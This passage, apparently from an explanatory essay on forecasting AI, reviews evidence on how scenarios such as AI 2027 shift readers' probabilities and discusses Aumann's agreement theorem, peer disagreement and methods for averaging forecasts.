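This is a problem for the step-by-step exercise in the previous section. Someone who spends an afternoon supposing that AI automates coding in 2027 may come away thinking it more likely, without having seen any new evidence. The obvious precaution is for readers to write down a probability for the first step before reading further, and to change it later only for a reason they could explain to someone else.

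### What scenarios did to Tetlock's experts

Business consultants have long sold scenarios as a way to reduce overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures, work out what could lead to each one, and supposedly become less sure of the future they had expected. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, and Tetlock collected their forecasts over almost 20 years.

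Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were the better forecasters. When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Some of these experts then worked through scenarios about the future of the Japanese economy and about whether Canada would break up, which was an open question because of Quebec's separatist movement. For Canada, Tetlock replaced the simple question with many branches that combined the separatists' election results, a referendum's outcome, the state of the economy and the level of acrimony. The experts gave each branch a probability. These probabilities should have added up to 1, because the branches covered every possibility and could not overlap.

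The probabilities added up to 1 on the simple question, but Collins reports that on the branches they added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 for the foxes. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the subject were most affected. They could easily think of ways for each branch to come true, so they took each one seriously and did not lower the probabilities of the others enough.

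Forecasters who run such exercises often finish by making people scale their numbers back until they add up to 1. Tetlock's foxes did this and still didn't return to where they had started. Their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. An invented reader of AI scenarios shows how this can happen:

| | Before | After dividing catastrophe into four routes | After scaling back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
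| AI causes a catastrophe | 20% | 12% for each route, 48% in all | 37.5% |
| It does not | 80% | 80% | 62.5% |
| Total | 100% | 128% | 100% |

Merely dividing catastrophe into four routes has nearly doubled the reader's estimate of its probability. If they had instead divided the good outcome into four routes and given each 30%, the same procedure would have cut that estimate from 20% to about 14%. Whoever chooses which outcome to describe in detail therefore has considerable influence over the estimate.

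The exercise left the hedgehogs no better and no worse. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, in a summary of the book, says they rejected the scenarios that did not suit their favourite theories, "in effect snorting in derision". So the method did not help the people it was meant to help, and it harmed those who cooperated with it. *AI 2027* also has readers like the hedgehogs.

This result is stronger evidence of inconsistent probabilities than of lost accuracy. Probabilities that add up to 1.58 are wrong whatever happens in Canada, but the loss of accuracy depends on the outcome. Canada stayed together, so anyone who had moved towards predicting a break-up got a worse score. If Quebec had left, open-mindedness might have seemed to improve accuracy. Two countries are also a small sample for judging a method's accuracy.

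A later experiment, co-authored by Tetlock, had results more favorable to scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, a probability course of the same length, or no training. The scenario course taught people to generate new futures and draw decision trees. It also warned them against the foxes' errors of predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. The researchers scored accuracy by average squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

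The scenario and probability courses both helped, but the probability course helped more. Among people working alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Midway through a question, scenario training made no difference to their score, while probability training improved it from 0.40 to 0.36. In the second year the team kept the probability course and dropped the scenario course. The result is some reassurance about teaching people to handle scenarios, but it is little evidence about the effect of reading a single gripping scenario that runs to 2030, because the questions stayed open for only about 100 days on average.

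### Considering the opposite

The simplest remedy is for readers to ask what they would think if things had turned out the other way. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, people with firm views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Such people usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing. The experimenters told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

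The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first, and the personality experiment gave a similar result. Telling people to be objective apparently doesn't help much, perhaps because they think they already are, but a specific question gives them something to do.

The question is easy to apply to AI. Someone impressed by how fast the time horizon of AI models has grown can ask whether they would trust the same measurements if the results had shown a slowdown. Someone who dismisses the measurements because coding tests are unlike real work can ask whether they raised that objection when the models were failing the tests. Both experiments concerned how people weigh evidence and judge other people, and they show that the question makes people more even-handed. It probably makes them more accurate too, but the experiments didn't test this, since neither had a future event against which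 to score a forecast.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario, which is a much more laborious way of considering the opposite and has a risk that the short question doesn't. If writing a story makes its ending seem more likely, someone who writes a rival scenario may just end up with a second inflated estimate. The two would cancel only if both stories were equally vivid.

### Several scenarios instead of one

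Many companies and governments try to avoid this by using three or four scenarios at once. Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous after the company responded well to the oil crisis of 1973. Nearly 40 years later, there was still little evidence on how the method affects people's judgement. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found just three earlier experiments, all on students.

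Two of those measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students became less confident after working with scenarios, widening the ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margins and market share. In a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students made forecasts over five decades on topics such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group that read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results could differ because only the later study had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

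Their own experiments used working experts and real decisions. American transport agencies wanted advice on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years, and invited company executives, government planners and others to one-day workshops. Each expert answered yes or no to the proposed investments beforehand and said how confident they were. They then read one of the scenarios, discussed its implications with a group that had read the same one, and answered again. After lunch they heard about all the scenarios and answered a third time.

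The result for confidence was null, because many judgements changed in each direction and the changes cancelled out. At a port, 198 of 285 judgements changed between the first round and the last, but average confidence only rose from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed, but the spread of confidence did not differ significantly.

Reading a single scenario moved experts towards the investments that suited it. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, the change was favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the group considered the investment wasteful, 69% of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% for all changed judgements. This evidence is weaker because the same experts voted on which investments were useful and then gave their individual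 advice. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their judgements least often, about 37% of the time, compared with 71% overall.

The last workshop is the best argument for using several scenarios. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between ways of investing that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. They chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. The statistical test treats the 351 recommendations as independent although they came from 27 people, so the result is less certain than the reported significance implies. None of the workshops had a control group, and a day's discussion with colleagues might have had the same effect without scenarios.

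Taken at face value, this finding means that people changed how they dealt with uncertainty, but not how confident they were in their advice. Similarly, someone who reads several AI scenarios might come to prefer policies that work in most of them without changing their timeline. That would be useful, but it would not make the timeline more accurate.

### Turning scenarios into questions

Tetlock later looked for a way to keep the imagination that scenarios provide without using them to set probabilities. He and Peter Scoblic proposed one in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Scenario planners think the future has too many possibilities to assign probabilities to, and prepare for several. Forecasters assign probabilities to precise questions about the next few months, which may have little to do with what matters in ten years. Scoblic and Tetlock want the planners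 to write several futures first. Somebody then works out what would probably happen early on if the world were heading toward each future, and turns these signs into a cluster of short-range questions. Forecasters answer the questions and are scored on their answers.

No single answer would show which future was coming, but a whole cluster of answers moving in one direction would be some evidence. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes the hope that governments could use this approach to avoid some nasty surprises and still decide what to prepare for first. The essay argues for combining the two methods but does not test the combination. It does give each method a role that the evidence supports. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome was feasible and setting bounds on its probability. They objected to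 using scenarios as the main way of estimating that probability.

Some material for such questions already exists in AI. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the think tank Centre for Future Generations built a set of scenarios for policymakers, starting with 25 factors that could shape the course of AI. It cut them to nine that seemed important and weren't merely causes or effects of each other, and defined each so that it either happens or doesn't. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to restrict the most powerful models. Adding a date would be enough to turn either into a question for forecasters.

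Nine yes-or-no answers give 512 possible combinations. The team threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into roughly ten types of future. It describes the results as "not predictive", and its selection process shows why. For example, it left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so to keep the number of scenarios down and because it thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, not because it thought the omitted futures were unlikely. Misuse therefore appears in every scenario with powerful open models because of how the team chose the scenarios, which is not evidence that misuse is nearly certain.

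The team also dropped futures in which America and China enter an all-out AI race even though AI has not sped up research, because it thought governments were unlikely to make AI such a priority unless it had. But governments can race because of what they expect AI to do. The set therefore omits an expensive race over a slow technology, which readers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor might consider one of the likelier futures.

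A set of scenarios can also have less variety than its size suggests because the groups writing them share ideas and feedback. The Centre drew on Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, exchanged feedback informally with the *AI 2027* team, and met regularly with other groups to criticise each other's drafts. This surely improved the drafts, but it also means that scenarios from the same circle are not independent opinions. The AI Futures Project's prize for rival scenarios may not add much variety either, since its examples of earlier work that would have qualified include *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, which hardly offers an opposing view.

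### Playing the scenario out

Role-play is another way to avoid a single storyline, since the players make the decisions and can surprise the author. The AI Futures Project has since reported running its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with players who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. It says that it and many players have found the exercise helpful for thinking about AGI. *Intelligence Rising* is an older game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In 2024 its organisers described patterns they had noticed over 43 games, such as how readily players fall into a race.

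That testimony comes from the people who run the games. Neither group has shown that players make more accurate forecasts afterwards, or even that their forecasts change in a consistent direction. Players may well learn about negotiating under pressure, or about how little time a government would have to respond. But a skilled organiser can also make a weak assumption feel solid, because everybody has spent four hours acting on it.

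The results of the games are not forecasts either. The *AI 2027* exercise starts partway through the scenario, so at best its results suggest what people might do from that point on, under the organisers' rules. A basic test of whether playing improves people's forecasts would take few resources. The organisers could choose players at random from a list of volunteers, ask everyone on the list the same questions about the following year, and a year later compare the players' accuracy with that of the other volunteers.

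### Newcomers and experts at a talk on AI risk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how a forceful case for AI catastrophe affected an audience, although the case came as a talk and not as a scenario. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Audience members answered anonymous surveys before and after the event.

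The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, and it rose to 56.9% afterwards. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

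The changes depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

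This is roughly what one would expect if people were learning. Newcomers heard arguments that the others already knew, so they had more reason to change their estimates. Kestin and Soares also point out that people's confidence tended to rise along with their estimates, which they take as a sign of real belief updating. But people persuaded only by a speaker's skill would also feel surer afterwards, so the rise in confidence can't show whether people were learning. Confidence rose most among those who had previously heard only a little.

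Another result is harder to explain as simple learning. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event. If the talk had only told newcomers what the experts already knew, the newcomers' estimates should have ended up near the experts'. Instead the two groups moved apart, and the people who knew least gave the highest figures afterwards. Perhaps the experts also knew replies that there was no time for in an hour-long event. Kestin and Soares suggest something similar about the experts who lowered their estimates, who may have been better placed to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments.

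The survey included only ten experts, and two of them account for their group's entire fall. The study had no control group, one of its authors was the speaker, and people who have just heard a talk may give the answer they think is expected. Nobody asked the audience again a month later. The survey makes it fairly plausible that a one-hour event can move newcomers' answers by about ten points, but it can't show whether they moved closer to the truth. The practical lesson for someone new to AI scenarios is to hear a well-informed critic before settling on a number.

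### When the people in the story read it

Some readers of *AI 2027* are in a position to change what happens, which experiments on scenarios don't account for. Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, which might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

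One critic of *AI 2027* takes this interview as a sign that the scenario has backfired and that people read it as a recommendation, whatever the intent. Most of its drama comes from the race with China, so an official who reads it quickly will remember the race and forget the warning about misaligned AI. The critic also thinks the story suits OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work, because in the slowdown ending the government effectively shuts down the leading company's American rivals and sells it most of their computing power.

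*AI 2027* anticipated part of this charge in a footnote. It says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that it is "emphatically" not doing so: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Kokotajlo also left OpenAI over concerns about safety, so he is unlikely to have been writing a business plan for the company. Another reader defended the scenario's effect on Vance, arguing that officials in Washington had treated China as the great rival for a decade before *AI 2027* appeared, so it was some progress that the vice president did not dismiss a pause outright.

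The footnote addresses what the authors wanted, but the critic's main complaint is about what readers do. A scenario can encourage a race that its authors dread. It can also alarm enough people that they prevent the disaster it describes, and its forecast will then look wrong. The AI Futures Project openly wants some influence of this second kind, since it hopes to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". The interview is very weak evidence of which effect *AI 2027* has had so far, because Vance's reason for racing was common in Washington before anyone had written the scenario, and he had probably heard it many times.

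## How far should one move on learning that an informed person disagrees?

Suppose two people read the same papers on AI progress, and one expects AGI around 2029 while the other expects it around 2050. Learning of the disagreement gives each of them some evidence, because an informed person presumably had reasons for their date. How far either should move depends mainly on what the other knows that they don't, and on whether they have a reason, independent of the dispute, to trust their own judgement more. The question has a mathematical answer for perfectly rational people, but philosophers disagree about what everyone else should do.

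### Why perfectly rational people can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold, even if they have seen different evidence. First, they have a common prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if neither had any private information. Second, they revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of evidence. Third, their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge: each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

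The proof assumes that Ann and Ben have a common prior, and that it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event a 70% probability and Ben gives it 40%. Then there is a range of possible situations, which both know they are in, and in every one of them Ann's private information would lead her to say 70% and Ben's would lead him to say 40%. Ann's probability for the event across the whole range must therefore be 70%, because an average of 70%s is 70%, and Ben's must be 40% for the same reason. But people with a common prior must give the event the same probability across the range, so Ann and Ben can't have different numbers.

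*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how people can reach this state by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising them after each announcement. If their information is finite, they always end up agreeing.

A four-outcome example in Aumann's paper can be restated as a card game. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben want to estimate the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card drawn is the 1.

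| Announcement | What the other person can infer |
|---|---|
| Ann: 50% | Nothing, since she would say 50% for a low card or a high one |
| Ben: 33% | The card isn't the 4, or he would have said 100% (Ann knew this already) |
| Ann: 50% | The card isn't the 3, because with a high card she would now say 0% |
| Ben: 50% | They agree |

Ann never changes her number, even after hearing Ben's view, and that is why Ben moves all the way to hers. If they had split the difference, they would both have said about 42%, which fits neither person's information. A review on the forum LessWrong of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, contrasts this process with haggling in a market. The theorem describes only people who each work out what the other must have seen.

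Agreement can take a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting numbers for as many rounds as one likes and then suddenly agree. Their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) shows that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, unless someone claims complete certainty and the next speaker disagrees. The *AI 2027* team has debated Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly without converging, but that doesn't by itself prove that anyone is being unreasonable.

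People can also agree too early. Suppose Ann and Ben each roll a fair die in private and consider the probability that their numbers match. Both say one in six, whatever they rolled, and announcing their probabilities again won't change that. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe such cases as rare for ideal reasoners. But the LessWrong reviewer points out that ordinary people soon lose track of what an announcement implies, so they need to share their observations and analysis as well as their probabilities.

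### How much evidence is behind a number?

Another of Aumann's examples shows why two people's probabilities alone may not be enough to determine how far each should move. Ann and Ben consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Ann should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 67% whether she has seen one head in one toss or three heads and a tail in four. Ben, who has seen a single tail, says 33%. If Ann's figure comes from four tosses, their combined evidence gives 57%, so Ben should move 24 points and Ann 10. If it comes from one toss, they should meet at 50%.

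Two people who already agree may also have reason to change their estimates. In an example from the LessWrong review, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice, and two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. If they saw the same flip, they should stay at 90%. If they saw different flips, they should both go to 99%. If they can't tell whether they saw the same flip, they should go to about 94%.

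It is often unclear whether AI forecasters who agree reached their estimates independently. Two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may have tested models separately for years, or they may both have formed their view by reading about METR's time horizons. Asking what their estimates rely on is usually more informative than asking for more precise estimates.

Disputes about AI also break the conditions of Aumann's theorem, which requires people to start from the same prior probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other often disagree, which might count against Harsanyi's view, although systematic biases could also explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of earlier technologies, while Kokotajlo's team starts from trends in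 computing power. If that difference didn't come from private information, exchanging probabilities can't remove it.

The other conditions are also poorly met. People use different definitions of AGI, so their forecasts may be about different events, and some sceptics decline to give numbers. People also don't follow Bayes' rule very closely, and even Tetlock's foxes changed their minds too little when events surprised them.

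If people are also unsure how to interpret the evidence, seeing more of it can increase their disagreement. For example, rising scores on coding tests will impress someone who thinks the tests resemble real work, but someone who suspects that companies train their models for the tests may take the same scores as confirmation.

### The case for giving a peer equal weight

Philosophers usually start with the simpler case of peers, two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks two weather forecasters with equal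 records should move towards each other if the same data lead one to a 55% chance of rain and the other to 45%.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" with an argument about track records. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races, and whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% sure that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about seventy times and must be the better judge, without having checked any results. Elga calls this absurd. A disagreement can't be evidence that the other person is the worse judge unless there was already some reason to think so.

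Under this view, people can still dismiss a ridiculous answer. If one friend says each person owes $28 and the other says $280, the first can be confident that the second made a mistake, because before doing the sum they would have expected an obviously absurd answer to be wrong.

Christensen uses a medical example to test the easier answer, that both people are reasonable and neither needs to move. Two doctors have the same evidence about a gravely ill patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35% confident. It would be strange for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the colleague's figure is just as well supported. It would also be strange for someone to build an expensive policy on their own AI forecast if they admit that a rival forecast is equally reasonable.

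Critics object that the equal weight view would force people to give up their opinions on almost every controversial subject. Elga replies that people on opposite sides of such subjects seldom count each other as peers. Someone who disagrees with a friend about abortion has probably also disagreed with her about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and thinks she was wrong about those too. They have no neutral way to judge her reliability on abortion, so the view doesn't require them to give her opinion the same weight as their own.

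This reply is too easy to apply to AI disputes. People who expect an explosion in AI research think Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about bottlenecks, diffusion and much else, so they can decline to treat them as peers on timelines, and Narayanan and Kapoor could do the same in return. Elga denies that this lets people ignore their opponents, because few people disagree about everything, and he thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show. The superforecasters and Carlsmith, for example, gave fairly similar answers on whether people could and would build powerful AI, so on those premises each had good reason to take the other seriously. A record of forecasts on unrelated subjects would be an even better basis for deciding whom to treat as a peer, since neither side's view of AI affects it.

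### The case for trusting one's own reading

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis 80% while the other gives it 20%, which is the right response to that evidence. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly accepts that the person at 20% may have reason to move up a little, but finds it implausible that both should move equally far.

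Kelly's second example is worse for the equal weight view. The evidence supports a probability of 30%, but both peers misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, this is now the reasonable thing for them to believe, although neither has looked at the evidence again. Kelly thinks that what people should believe depends on all of their evidence, which includes the original facts as well as the opinions of peers.

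Kelly's view is hard to follow because the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure as the person who read it correctly, so "stick to your view if you were right" gives neither of them much help. The equal weight view also has a problem. Plenty of capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should lower their confidence in it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*.

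Both sides, Kelly included, agree that someone who knows only what the peers think should weigh the peers' opinions equally. Most newcomers to AI forecasting are close to this situation, and they have little reason to side with the forecaster who writes best. Someone who has spent months on the evidence has more than the peers' opinions to rely on, and Kelly's argument gives them some licence to move less than halfway. They would be wise to use that licence sparingly, since their opponents have often spent months on the evidence too.

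### When the standards are in dispute

Both approaches may fail for some disagreements. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, observes that an ordinary argument relies on many things both people accept. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, because both trust the record book. In a "deep" disagreement, the principles that would normally settle an argument are in dispute, and Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure could resolve it. His example is abortion, where people can agree on every biological fact and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus.

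Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects this conclusion, partly because he counts both people suspending judgement as a rational resolution. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, says Fogelin's pessimism can be read as claiming either that fundamental principles are by their nature closed to argument or that the people involved just lack common ground. The second reading is more hopeful, because people who lack common ground can sometimes find some.

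Parts of the AI dispute look deep in Fogelin's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenario forecasting as a method, and Carlsmith's last premise, on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is largely a moral question. But for much of the dispute, both sides can check the same facts, such as how many doctors use chatbots or how long a task an AI can finish, even if they disagree about what the figures imply. Fogelin warns that a heated or unresolved disagreement need not be deep, and he doesn't claim that deep ones are common.

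Unresolved disagreement can also be useful. In *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, Lougheed (2018) argues that inquiry benefits when people keep opposed positions instead of all moving towards each other. If everyone in a field settled on the average timeline, few people would look hard for evidence against it. Researchers can partly avoid the conflict between updating on disagreement and preserving it by using a blended estimate for decisions while working on the theory they find most promising.

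### Two ways to combine 20% and 0.12%

Someone who decides to blend two probabilities still has to choose a method. In one study of AI risk, a group of worried participants and a group of sceptics gave median probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The obvious method is the arithmetic mean:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%

The other common method converts each probability into odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

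√(4 × 832) ≈ 57.7

The combined odds are therefore 1 to 57.7, a probability of about 1.7%. The first method gives a risk six times as high as the second from the same two opinions. If a precaution were worth taking only when the risk exceeded 5%, it would be justified under the first method but not the second.

The two methods also respond to different changes of opinion:

| Worried group | Sceptical group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
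|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

When the sceptics become ten times more sceptical, the arithmetic mean barely changes. Defenders of the geometric mean think this discards information, since a well-informed person needs strong evidence to give a very low probability. A comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in a hundred million and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good investment.

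The post itself defends the arithmetic mean, which is the right method if one of the forecasters has a roughly correct picture of the world and nobody knows which. The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.4%. Scaling the figures up to 100% fixes the total, but then the estimate for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

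Commenters reply that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, taking the geometric mean of the odds has produced more accurate forecasts than averaging the probabilities. This is useful evidence for ordinary forecasting questions, but much weaker evidence for a catastrophe that may happen once and that few of the forecasters would survive to score.

Neither method is right when people have independent evidence. If the starting probability was 50% and two experts with separate evidence both end up at 25%, the combined probability is 10%. If they instead started at 10% and both moved up to 25%, the combined probability is 50%.

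For the 20% and the 0.12%, the arithmetic mean's assumption seems closer to the truth. The two groups had access to much the same facts and disagreed mostly about how the world works, so the main uncertainty is which group is right. A reader can still give the groups unequal weight. Someone who thinks the worried group has only a one in ten chance of being right gets a risk of 2.1%, which is higher than the geometric mean.

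### Why an average can beat its members

Timelines are dates rather than probabilities, and for these there is an exact result about averaging. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their mean. To derive the identity, call the true value *t*, a prediction *x* and the mean prediction *m*. Each person's error splits into two parts:

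*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*)

Averaging this over everyone removes the last term, because the distances above and below the mean cancel. The average squared error therefore equals diversity plus the squared error of the mean, and rearranging this gives Page's identity.

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2027, 2033 and 2045, and it arrives in 2029. Their mean is 2035.

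| Forecast | Error in years | Squared error | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 64 |
| 2033 | +4 | 16 | −2 | 4 |
| 2045 | +16 | 256 | +10 | 100 |
| Average | | 92 | | 56 |

The mean is six years late, so its squared error is 36, and 92 − 56 = 36. But two of the three forecasters did better than the mean. As *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains, the average is guaranteed only to do better, in expectation, than an answer picked at random. Someone with good reason to think one forecaster is better than the rest may do well to ignore the average.

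Adding more diverse opinions does not necessarily improve a crowd's forecast. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of related work by Page, warns of a basic mathematical error in using the identity to argue for diversity. If a fourth forecaster joins the example and says 2075, diversity rises from 56 to 342, but the average squared error rises more, from 92 to 598. The mean moves to 2045, and its squared error rises from 36 to 256.

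*Collective Error = Average Individual Error* adds that the benefit comes from scoring by squared error, which penalizes large mistakes heavily. On some other scales, averaging would make the expected score worse, but nobody would take that as a reason to stop listening to other people. The identity describes the effect of averaging numbers, not the effect of hearing an argument and changing one's mind, which may be worth much more.

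### Crowds that share their mistakes

An average works well when people's mistakes are unrelated and cancel out. Page gives a formula for the expected squared error of a crowd of *n* people:

bias² + variance/*n* + covariance × (*n* − 1)/*n*

Bias is the error the crowd would make on average, variance measures how widely each person's predictions scatter, and covariance measures how far people err in the same direction. The variance term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the covariance term doesn't. Suppose each forecaster has no bias and a typical error of ten years, so the variance is 100. The last column shows a crowd whose covariance is 50.

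| Number of forecasters | Typical error with unrelated mistakes | Typical error with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 4.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 25 | 2 years | 7.2 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 7.1 years |

A thousand forecasters who share the same mistakes may do no better than two whose mistakes are unrelated. AI forecasters share sources and feedback much as the scenario writers do, so a survey of a hundred of them may contain far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. Adding a sceptic who relies on economic history is then more useful than adding another reader of METR's charts, provided that the sceptic's errors aren't much larger. Sceptics share sources too, so ten who all rely on the slow spread of electricity also provide fewer than ten independent opinions.

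### Does talking help?

Discussion should spread good arguments, but it also makes people more alike, and experiments have found both effects. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions five times. When the students saw other people's answers between rounds, their answers converged and their confidence rose, but the crowd's collective answer didn't improve much. By Page's identity, if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average person must have become more accurate, so the students gained by copying each other even though an outsider who wanted the best estimate gained almost nothing.

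In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then formed groups of five, talked, and agreed on an answer. Averaging the answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual answers. People within a group could exchange reasons as well as numbers, and the groups didn't hear each other, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the rest. This suggests that AI forecasters should argue in several separate groups before anyone combines their estimates. But questions about 2040 are much harder than general-knowledge questions, and discussion can't give a group facts that nobody has.

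Like-minded people don't always become more extreme when they learn each other's views, and they can become more accurate. In 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked people factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to give different answers. People answered, saw the estimates of others from their own party, and answered again. Both parties became more accurate and the gap between them narrowed, perhaps because those with the worst answers moved the most. The participants exchanged only numbers, on questions with known answers, so the result may not extend to a circle of AI researchers who swap arguments and care what their friends think of them.

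When everyone in a group agrees, one common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with any of three kinds of appointed devil's advocate. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know the person making it is playing a part. The researchers measured the quality of people's thinking rather than the accuracy of their forecasts, but their result gives some reason to invite Narayanan or Kapoor to a discussion of *AI 2027* instead of asking one of its admirers to argue their side.

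## Does a good short-term record show whose long-term forecast to trust?

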